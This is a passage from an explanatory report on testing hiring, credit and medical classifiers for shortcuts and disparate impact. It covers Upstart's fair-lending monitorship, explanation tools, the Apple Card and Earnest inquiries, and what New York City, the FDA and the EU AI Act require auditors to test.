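2. Give each applicant the balloon-game results of another applicant picked at random, leave the other games alone, and run the model again.
3. Recalculate the recommendation rates for each group, and count how many individual decisions changed.
4. Repeat for each game, and then for pairs of games, in case two of them carry the same information.

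Suppose the model originally recommends 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If shuffling the balloon game results changes these numbers to 49 and 51, a ratio of 0.96, the balloon game accounts for nearly all of the gap. Counting the changed decisions would reveal reliance on a game even if the ratio stayed the same. But it would not detect the effect of old phones unless somebody had recorded which phone each person used or thought to simulate the delay.

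The auditor would then need to know whether the balloon results predict good work. Existing hires are a poor guide, because most had to score above 0.5 and so played in similar ways. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. If bold and cautious players are both hired and perform equally well, the feature is a shortcut. This test is slow, because detecting a modest correlation of 0.2 between a feature and performance four times out of five takes about 194 hires. Most positions would provide fewer than that, so employers would have to pool results for similar jobs.

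The check for adverse impact is much quicker, and a vendor can do it before a model rejects anyone. An employer that has used the games before can run the new model on past applicants for the same position instead of a general sample of past players. With about 170 applicants from each of two groups, the check would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recommendation rates of 60% and 45%.

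## Credit models: altered applications, explanation tools and proxies

Some lenders quote a price online before an applicant commits to borrowing. An outsider can therefore easily run a paired perturbation test on a live credit model by changing one fact in the application and comparing the quotes.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, a US advocacy group, did this with Upstart, an online platform whose machine-learning model approves and prices personal loans for partner banks. The model considers applicants' education as well as the usual credit records. For the group's *Educational Redlining* (2020), staff requested quotes for a hypothetical 24-year-old analyst in New York City who had a bachelor's degree, earned $50,000, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. They changed only the college. The table gives the quotes for New York University (NYU), for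 Howard, a historically Black university, and for New Mexico State, where most students are Hispanic. APR is the yearly cost of the loan, including fees.

| College | APR | Origination fee | Total repaid over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would repay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. The fee comes out of the $30,000, so the Howard graduate would also receive $729 less, which brings the full difference to about $4,200.

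On a three-year loan, the difference in total repayments was only $583, partly because a shorter loan accrues less interest. The gap in APRs was also smaller, at two percentage points instead of five, with rates of about 13.5% for NYU and 15.5% for Howard when calculated from the three-year totals. The effect of the college therefore depended on the rest of the application, and what Howard graduates paid on average can't be determined from quotes for one invented analyst.

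The quotes are strong evidence that Upstart's model relied on the applicant's college, but they don't show which property of the college mattered. Howard and NYU differ in their students' race, admission test scores and later earnings. Senator Warren's office presumed in its review that the test scores explained the gap. An auditor could check this by comparing quotes for Howard with quotes for a mostly White college that has the same average score. Equal quotes would suggest that the model was using the scores, although Howard's graduates would still pay more than NYU's.

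Upstart disputed the Center's findings and said its own fair-lending tests, which it reported to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), had found no unlawful discrimination. Results the CFPB published in 2019 appeared to compare Upstart's model with a hypothetical one based on FICO credit scores. The Center correctly objected that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of education. A model could approve more people of every race than an older scoring system does and still charge Howard graduates more than otherwise identical NYU graduates.

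### An independent monitor with a copy of the model

In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, assisted by the machine-learning company Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor had to find out whether the model disadvantaged any protected group and, if so, whether there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model or policy that meets the lender's needs about as well and does less harm to the group.

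Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000.

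This adjustment would help Howard but not New Mexico State, where the largest group made up 58.8% of students in the Center's figures. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its results neither confirm nor refute the Center's test.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the second of the monitor's four reports, describes the access it had. Upstart supplied a list of the model's inputs and data on past borrowers. The monitor built a close copy of the model, which it could retrain, and checked promising results in Upstart's own systems. It could also run Upstart's software for turning predictions into loan offers, which works in three stages:

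1. The model predicts the chance that a borrower will default and the chance that they will repay early, which costs investors interest.
2. A pricing program converts these predictions into an APR.
3. The platform makes an offer if the APR is below a lender's maximum and otherwise rejects the applicant.

Upstart did not know applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and home addresses. A person with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being White counted as half a member of each group.

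The monitor compared approval rates using the impact ratio used in hiring, with White applicants as the comparison group for race. It looked for alternatives if a ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.80, because an automated model is easier to adjust than a hiring procedure. In early 2021 the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher prices, but the differences were too small to trigger a search for alternatives.

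The approval and price results are linked because a lender with a low maximum APR rejects people who could get an expensive loan from another lender. The monitor ran this test with the rules of a large partner bank that had the highest maximum APR, so the approval gap could be wider at banks with lower maximums.

### Testing inputs as proxies

Many inputs to a credit model carry some information about race, sex or age. Under lending law, an input is a close proxy only if it helps the model solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected trait. Using a close proxy counts as intentional discrimination, even if no group ends up with worse results.

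The monitor looked for close proxies in three steps:

1. It trained simple models to predict a trait from all of Upstart's inputs and compared them with random guesses that matched each group's share of borrowers.
2. It ranked the inputs by how much each one revealed about the trait.
3. If some inputs stood out, it retrained the lending model on members of one group only, with and without those inputs. Within a single group, an input can't improve predictions by revealing who belongs to the group, so any improvement must have another source.

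The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms. The results for sex and age come from the third report of Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022).

| Trait | Random guesses | Best simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

No single input revealed much about race or sex, so the monitor stopped after the second step for both. Several inputs revealed age, including the year of an applicant's latest degree. These inputs improved predictions even when the monitor trained the model only on younger or only on older borrowers, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not close proxies for age. It still advised Upstart to make the graduation year even less precise.

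These tests could miss some proxies. The race labels were estimates, and label errors limit how well any model can predict them, so the inputs may reveal more about race than the table suggests. The third step can show that an input is not *solely* a proxy, but the definition also covers inputs that are *largely* proxies. Graduation year could still pass if it helped the model mostly by revealing age and only slightly in other ways. The monitor described the improvements within age groups as statistically significant but "not large".

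The monitor also warned that its method would not detect a proxy that a complex model might form internally by combining harmless inputs, so it did not rule out proxies.

### Searching for a fairer model

Because of the approval gap for Black applicants, the monitor searched for alternative models. It retrained Upstart's model with many combinations of the existing inputs and adjusted settings, then measured each version's prediction error and approval ratios. It rejected versions that were meaningfully less accurate or that created a new gap for another group.

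Two versions received most attention. The public report leaves out most of the approval ratios.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

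The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which puts any alternative at a disadvantage. When the monitor looked only at defaults, Model 2 was as accurate as the existing model. Its extra error probably came mostly from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't show whether a borrower can afford the loan.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the underlying model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on its current and future models.

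The search had two limitations. It used only inputs that Upstart already had, so it couldn't find a fairer source of the same information. It also used data only from people who had received loans. If Upstart had wrongly rejected applicants who would have repaid, neither its model nor any alternative could learn this. As in hiring, accepting a small random sample of the people the model rejects would reduce this problem.

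### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), says that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. Upstart agreed to look for alternative models whenever an approval ratio was below 0.90. But Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how accurate an alternative must be before a lender has to use it.

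An invented example shows the disagreement. Suppose a lender divides its data into five parts and measures the error of two models on each.

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Fairer model | 485 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 525 | 505 |

The monitor asked how much the current model's average error might vary by chance. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the five results divided by the square root of five:

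15.8 / √5 ≈ 7.1

The current model's average normally falls between about 493 and 507. The fairer model averages 505, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart compared the models on each part of the data and would reject the fairer one because it is 5 points worse on every part.

Upstart's method is the better way to compare the models' accuracy, because a difficult batch of loans raises both models' errors and the effect cancels out. The monitor's range also depends on the amount of testing. It was 10 points on either side with five parts and would have been about 5 points with 15. A lender could therefore shrink the range, and with it the room for fairer models, by testing more.

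But a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. The monitor trained another pair of models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This result is only suggestive, because the monitor had used some later data to choose the fairer model's inputs, which may have helped it. The monitor's broader objection is convincing. A developer tunes the existing model to do well on a particular measure, so a fairer version will usually do slightly worse on that measure, and a lender that accepts no drop in performance will rarely adopt one.

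Lenders would do better to decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy would matter to the business. The monitor reports that some already do. They may, for example, accept a fairer model if it lowers their accuracy measure by no more than 5%, because they would not rebuild an ordinary model over a decline of that size.

### What the college adds

A pen mark beside a mole has no bearing on cancer, so if a test shows that a classifier relies on pen marks, the developer knows something needs fixing. An applicant's college is harder to judge because, like income, it can carry information about race and still help predict repayment, by affecting what graduates earn. The Center cites research finding that a college's selectivity has little or no effect on earnings, but a college could still be a proxy for race even if the effect were large.

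For a credit model, then, the paired test is only a first step. The auditor also has to ask whether the college adds accuracy that no fairer input could supply. Answering this requires retraining the model with different inputs, as in this invented example:

| Inputs | AUC for repayment | Approval rate of Black applicants divided by that of White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Credit record and college | 0.720 | 0.82 |
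| Credit record only | 0.700 | 0.91 |
| Credit record and the applicant's own bank transactions | 0.719 | 0.91 |

The third row shows that the applicant's own conduct supplies nearly all the accuracy that the college did, so the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is much smaller than the first two rows suggest. Keeping the college for the remaining 0.001 would be hard to defend, but a lender that required a fairer model to be at least as accurate would keep it.

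### Tools that explain a credit decision

Retraining is expensive, so a lender might try to find the problem by using an explanation tool to see which inputs most affect its model's output. US lenders must also tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and some use tools based on Shapley values to generate those reasons.

FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluated tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. FinRegLab, a research organisation in Washington, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), they applied the tools to a range of lending models to see when the resulting information could help lenders meet their legal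 duties. They also compared automated methods of reducing bias with lenders' traditional ones.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a shorter paper from the project, reports that automated tools that search through many alternative models can improve measures of fairness. This fits the Upstart monitor's experience. A search shows what would happen if the lender built a different model, which an explanation of its existing model does not.

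Explanations are particularly hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose a lender has two facts about each college: its former students' default rate, and how little its graduates earn. Measure both in standard deviations from the average college, with higher numbers meaning more defaults or lower earnings, and suppose their correlation is 0.9. The lender's model uses only the first:

predicted risk = 10% + 4 × default rate

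The model rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. For an applicant whose college has a value of 2 on both measures, the predicted risk is 18%, which is 8 percentage points above average. Two tools based on Shapley values divide those 8 points differently.

Tool A changes one input while holding the other fixed. Changing the earnings figure has no effect, so the tool attributes all 8 points to the default rate.

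Tool B uses the known input to estimate the unknown one. Given only an earnings figure of 2, it estimates a default rate of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and so a risk of 17.2%. Revealing earnings first therefore adds 7.2 points, and revealing the default rate next adds 0.8. In the reverse order, the default rate adds 8 points and earnings add nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 4.4 points for the default rate and 3.6 for earnings.

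| | Default rate | Low earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Points attributed by Tool A | 8.0 | 0 |
| Points attributed by Tool B | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Predicted risk after setting this input to the average | 10% (approved) | 18% (rejected) |

The last row is a paired perturbation test, which shows that the model relies only on the default rate. Tool B's arithmetic is correct, but it measures how much each input reveals about the score, not whether the model uses that input. If the lender told this applicant that graduates' low earnings contributed to the rejection, that explanation would be false.

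An auditor can check any explanation tool by changing the inputs it ranks highest, then some it ranks low. If the tool correctly identifies what the model relies on, changing the first group should alter far more decisions. The check is less reliable when inputs are closely correlated, because changing one alone can create an unrealistic case. For example, hardly any real college combines an average default rate with very low earnings, and a complex model may behave oddly on such an unfamiliar combination.

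Correlation also makes a shortcut hard to remove. Suppose the lender deletes the default rate and retrains. The new model would learn

predicted risk = 10% + 3.6 × low earnings

and give the same applicant a risk of 17.2%, which is still a rejection. An auditor who checked only that the default rate had gone would report a repair that barely changed anything.

Upstart's monitor encountered this problem in real data. Many of the inputs were nearly identical, so a ranking could single out one when similar inputs mattered just as much. The monitor therefore merged the inputs into uncorrelated combinations and removed those that most strongly predicted race. It had to remove about 200 combinations before predictions of race were no better than guessing. The monitor took this as a sign that no single combination was an important proxy. It also means that deleting a few inputs would not have removed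 the information about race.

### Apple Card and equally creditworthy applicants

In November 2019 customers complained on social media that Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs, discriminated against women. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The department reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed witnesses and applicants, and analysed underwriting data for about 400,000 New Yorkers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *New York State Department of Financial Services Determines Apple, Goldman Sachs Did* (2021).

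The regulator had much better data than the customers, who could compare their results only with those of people they knew. But FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* reports that the finding concerned men and women with "equivalent credit characteristics". Such a comparison can reveal whether a lender treats similar applicants differently, but not whether the credit characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage.

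Suppose a lender approves 90% of people with strong credit records and 30% of people with weak ones, regardless of sex. If 60 of 100 men have strong records but only 40 of 100 women do, the lender approves 66 men and 54 women, so the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.82. Comparing men and women with equivalent records would show no difference. Upstart's monitor deliberately did not adjust for creditworthiness, so it would have started looking for a less discriminatory alternative.

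Whether that gap is unfair depends on why the records differ. If women in this example have weaker records because banks listed couples' shared accounts under the husband's name, those records are a poor guide to how well the women repay. Linda Lacewell, the superintendent of the New York regulator, seemed to recognise this limit when she said that credit scoring in its current form and the laws against lending discrimination needed strengthening.

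The inquiry also criticised customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, according to Banking Dive. Approved customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, until the companies changed that policy.

### Earnest and the default rates of colleges

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Earnest's model had used the cohort default rate, which *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes as an average rate of loan defaults associated with particular colleges. The attorney general alleged that this led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants.

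The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest had failed to guard against unequal results, both in its model and in staff decisions, and had sent rejected applicants inaccurate and vague explanations. Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the default rate and a rule that excluded applicants because of their immigration status. It must also set up written policies and oversight for its use of AI, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*.

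Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations or decided whether the default rate added accuracy that a fairer input could not have. Removing the input does not guarantee fairer lending, as the example with two correlated facts about a college shows, so Earnest would need to retrain the model and compare approval rates again.

It should not have taken an investigation to find this input. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center, the CFPB warned in 2012 that lenders' use of cohort default rates could reduce minority borrowers' access to credit and raise their costs. The CFPB then told its examiners to look for the practice, and another federal regulator took action against Sallie Mae Bank over it. Anyone at Earnest who knew this history could have flagged the input by reading the list of variables before the model scored its first applicant. Reading a list of variables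 would not have exposed the problem with portable scanners at Mount Sinai, because the scanners were not a listed input.

The two inquiries have complementary weaknesses. The New York inquiry compared decisions across a large group of applicants, so it could miss harm that comes through the credit record. The Massachusetts inquiry targeted one input with a known history, so it depended on somebody already suspecting that input.

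### The federal rule since 2026

The searches for fairer models at Upstart followed from a legal doctrine called disparate impact, under which a lender can break the law without intending to discriminate. A neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful if it serves no legitimate business need, or if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

The CFPB has now issued a final rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, does not provide for disparate-impact claims. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency published the rule on April 22, 2026, with an effective date of July 21. The CFPB had already stopped using the disparate-impact doctrine when supervising lenders and was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to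 Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Four organisations sued on May 27 to challenge the rule, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Two are fair-housing and community groups. The others are BLDS, the firm of the statistician who worked on the Upstart monitorship, and SolasAI, one of the companies in FinRegLab's study. Both offer services that help lenders detect and reduce discrimination in their models (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise.

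Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules.

For unsecured personal loans like those on Upstart's platform, the CFPB's rule removes the federal legal reason to look for a fairer model when approval rates differ. Lenders must still avoid close proxies. At Upstart, the monitor's proxy tests found none, but its comparison of approval rates found a gap and led to a model that would have narrowed it. A lender that now runs only proxy tests would miss both such a gap and a model that could narrow it, and in Massachusetts it could still face the kind of claim that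 Earnest settled.

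## What regulators require to be tested

New York City requires employers to audit their hiring software, the FDA reviews medical devices before companies can sell them, and the European Union's AI Act will cover medicine, hiring and credit. A classifier that relies heavily on shortcuts could satisfy all three sets of rules.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to software that employers and employment agencies use to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that it uses the tool.

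The law requires an outcome audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor compares the groups by their impact ratios.

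Employers must publish the ratios but don't have to reach 0.8 or any other minimum, although a low ratio could create legal risk under federal discrimination law. Even a required minimum of 0.8 would not exclude shortcuts that affect every group equally, such as marking down PDF résumés. A tool that picked applicants at random would also usually pass if enough people applied. An auditor can calculate the ratios from a log of past decisions without submitting any résumés to the tool.

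The audit can also miss the differences between groups it is meant to find. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Pooling several positions can also hide a gap, as it did with the pymetrics models.

Missing data cause another problem, because the auditor can compare only applicants whose race and sex are on record. In this invented example, half the applicants did not state their race:

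| | Race recorded | Race not recorded | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 50 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 105 of 200 |
| Black applicants selected | 45 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 70 of 200 |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The auditor would report 0.90. After allowing for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8, although this does not show that they are likely to.

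The audits don't cover age, disability or pregnancy. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the study also found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the law.

### How many employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

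Employers that haven't published a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 may not be breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same model and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

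It also makes the published results hard to interpret. In the 13 separate audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But an employer with a low ratio has a good reason not to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a year of one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about the tools that other employers use.

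The New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

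The department accepted most of the recommendations and said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration would be a good time to run a paired perturbation test, but the law does not require such a test. Stricter enforcement would mostly produce more outcome audits.

### What the FDA needs before clearance

Most AI devices enter the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device need not use AI. By August 2024, 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list had come through this route, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

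Manufacturers using this route generally don't have to run a new clinical trial. The comparison can also carry a fault from one product to the next. If an older pneumothorax tool relied on chest drains, a new one that also relied on them could match its accuracy.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

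| Evidence found | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 |
| Trial results posted on the public register | 12 |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
| Trial measured an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 |

Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Nine reported results by subgroup, most often sex or age.

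The paper's title overstates the result. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own summaries, and they acknowledge they could have missed unregistered studies and manufacturers' private tests. Many more devices have had some clinical testing. RAPS reports that 55.9% of the 903 devices had clinical performance studies when the FDA authorised them. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that a retrospective analysis was reported for 68.6% of orthopaedic devices, a formal trial for 8.6%, and no clinical testing for 22.8%.

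For detecting shortcuts, the kind of test matters more than the number of tests. A retrospective study measures accuracy on stored cases, where the invented drain detector scored 96.2%. The detector never finds an untreated collapsed lung, so a trial that measured patients' health would probably show no benefit. Neither the trial nor splitting the results by sex or age would reveal why. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not count how many manufacturers had compared performance on patients with and without a treatment cue.

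### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) gives a ruler in melanoma photographs as an example of a shortcut feature. It also warns that a model can learn the features of particular scanners or clinics, and that such errors are especially hard to find when the validation data contain the same misleading cue as the training data.

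The draft recommends that manufacturers:

- test on data from sites that supplied no training data, and keep those data away from the developers (three geographically diverse US sites may be enough);
- report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site, equipment and other relevant confounding factors;
- check how the model copes with foreseeable changes in its inputs, where the risk justifies it;
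- plan how to monitor performance after release.

These are good recommendations. Separate results for each site would have exposed the inflated AUC in the pneumonia study, and a check on foreseeable changes could test the effect of pen marks or scale bars.

A classifier that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs could still pass if doctors at all three test sites usually drained collapsed lungs before the X-ray. To catch it, the manufacturer would have to recognize drains as a confounding factor and record them. Even then, the draft doesn't call for subgroups large enough to support a statistical conclusion unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about those subgroups.

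The recommendations are also not binding, as the document defines "should" to mean recommended, not required. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a missed pneumothorax may look like an ordinary error. Monitoring for changes in performance won't reveal a shortcut that was present from the start unless something else changes, such as a hospital starting to X-ray patients before inserting a chest drain. The FDA's quality-system rules cover this kind of monitoring, but the agency generally doesn't check whether manufacturers comply with them during a 510(k) review.

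### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, software that selects job applicants or judges people's creditworthiness is high-risk, and so are AI medical devices that need outside certification. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Older descriptions that give August 2026 are out of date.

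Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer than the New York law to requiring a search for shortcuts. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to prevent them. The data must also suit the setting where customers will use the system. A provider could use a tool such as G-AUDIT for this examination, which would take place before the system had harmed anyone.

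But the article doesn't specify which cues to examine. A provider that compared only age, sex and race could conclude it had met its duty without recording chest drains. A hiring tool that favoured one file format might fall outside the duty to look for bias, because that preference doesn't necessarily endanger anyone's health or discriminate against a protected group.

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before selling it, using measures and thresholds they defined in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions must state the accuracy. The maker of the drain detector could set a threshold of 95% accuracy, pass its own test and truthfully state 96.2% in the instructions.

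The Act also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their operating environment, and this robustness requirement would be harder to meet honestly. A skin-cancer classifier that flags every harmless mole when a scale bar is in the picture would be difficult to defend under it. However, someone would first have to test for that flaw, and the Act doesn't prescribe paired perturbation tests.

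Providers of hiring and credit systems normally check their own compliance and sign a declaration. A notified body, an organisation designated by a national government to assess products, checks medical devices that need outside certification. National authorities can demand the documentation and the training and test data, as well as the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. This is far more access than a New York auditor is guaranteed, but authorities will usually ask for it only once a product is on the market. Systems already on sale when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

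### How much an auditor should see

Cen and Alur point out that Local Law 144's rules don't specify how auditors get access to the algorithm or what evidence they collect. An audit based on a log of decisions involves less than black-box access, which Cen and Alur consider the minimum. Wright and colleagues add that employers and their auditors usually lack access to a vendor's training data and internal systems.

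Casper and colleagues consider that minimum too low. They argue that an auditor limited to queries can't study the parts of a product separately, such as a model and the filter that screens its inputs. The auditor's choice of queries also biases the results, and seeing the developer's own test results would help the auditor choose queries. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators false confidence.

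Vendors have real reasons to resist giving auditors more access. A model and its data are trade secrets, and Cen and Alur acknowledge that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Leaked weights could help people misuse or deceive the model. Medical and credit data contain private records that a vendor may have no right to share. Casper and colleagues also note the less respectable motive of avoiding an audit that may reveal poor performance and expose the developer to legal claims.

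In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right for shortcuts. Reading a neural network's code would not show that it relies on chest drains, whereas erasing the drains and scoring the images again would. But the comparison omits the training data, which an auditor could use to identify drains as a feature worth erasing.

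Casper and colleagues describe several ways for developers to give auditors more access while limiting leaks. Auditors could work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do, or sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. They could also run their analyses through an interface that never releases the model's weights.

Another proposal, especially suited to finding shortcuts, is for the vendor to give the auditor a mock model and mock data. The auditor writes and debugs a test on them, and the vendor then runs it on the real model and data. An auditor of a pneumothorax tool could use this to measure how strongly each recorded cue predicts the label, then alter the riskiest cues and count how many diagnoses change. Only the tables of results would need to leave the vendor's servers, so patients' images and the model's weights would stay private. The auditor would still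 need assurance that the vendor had used the real data and the version of the model it sells.
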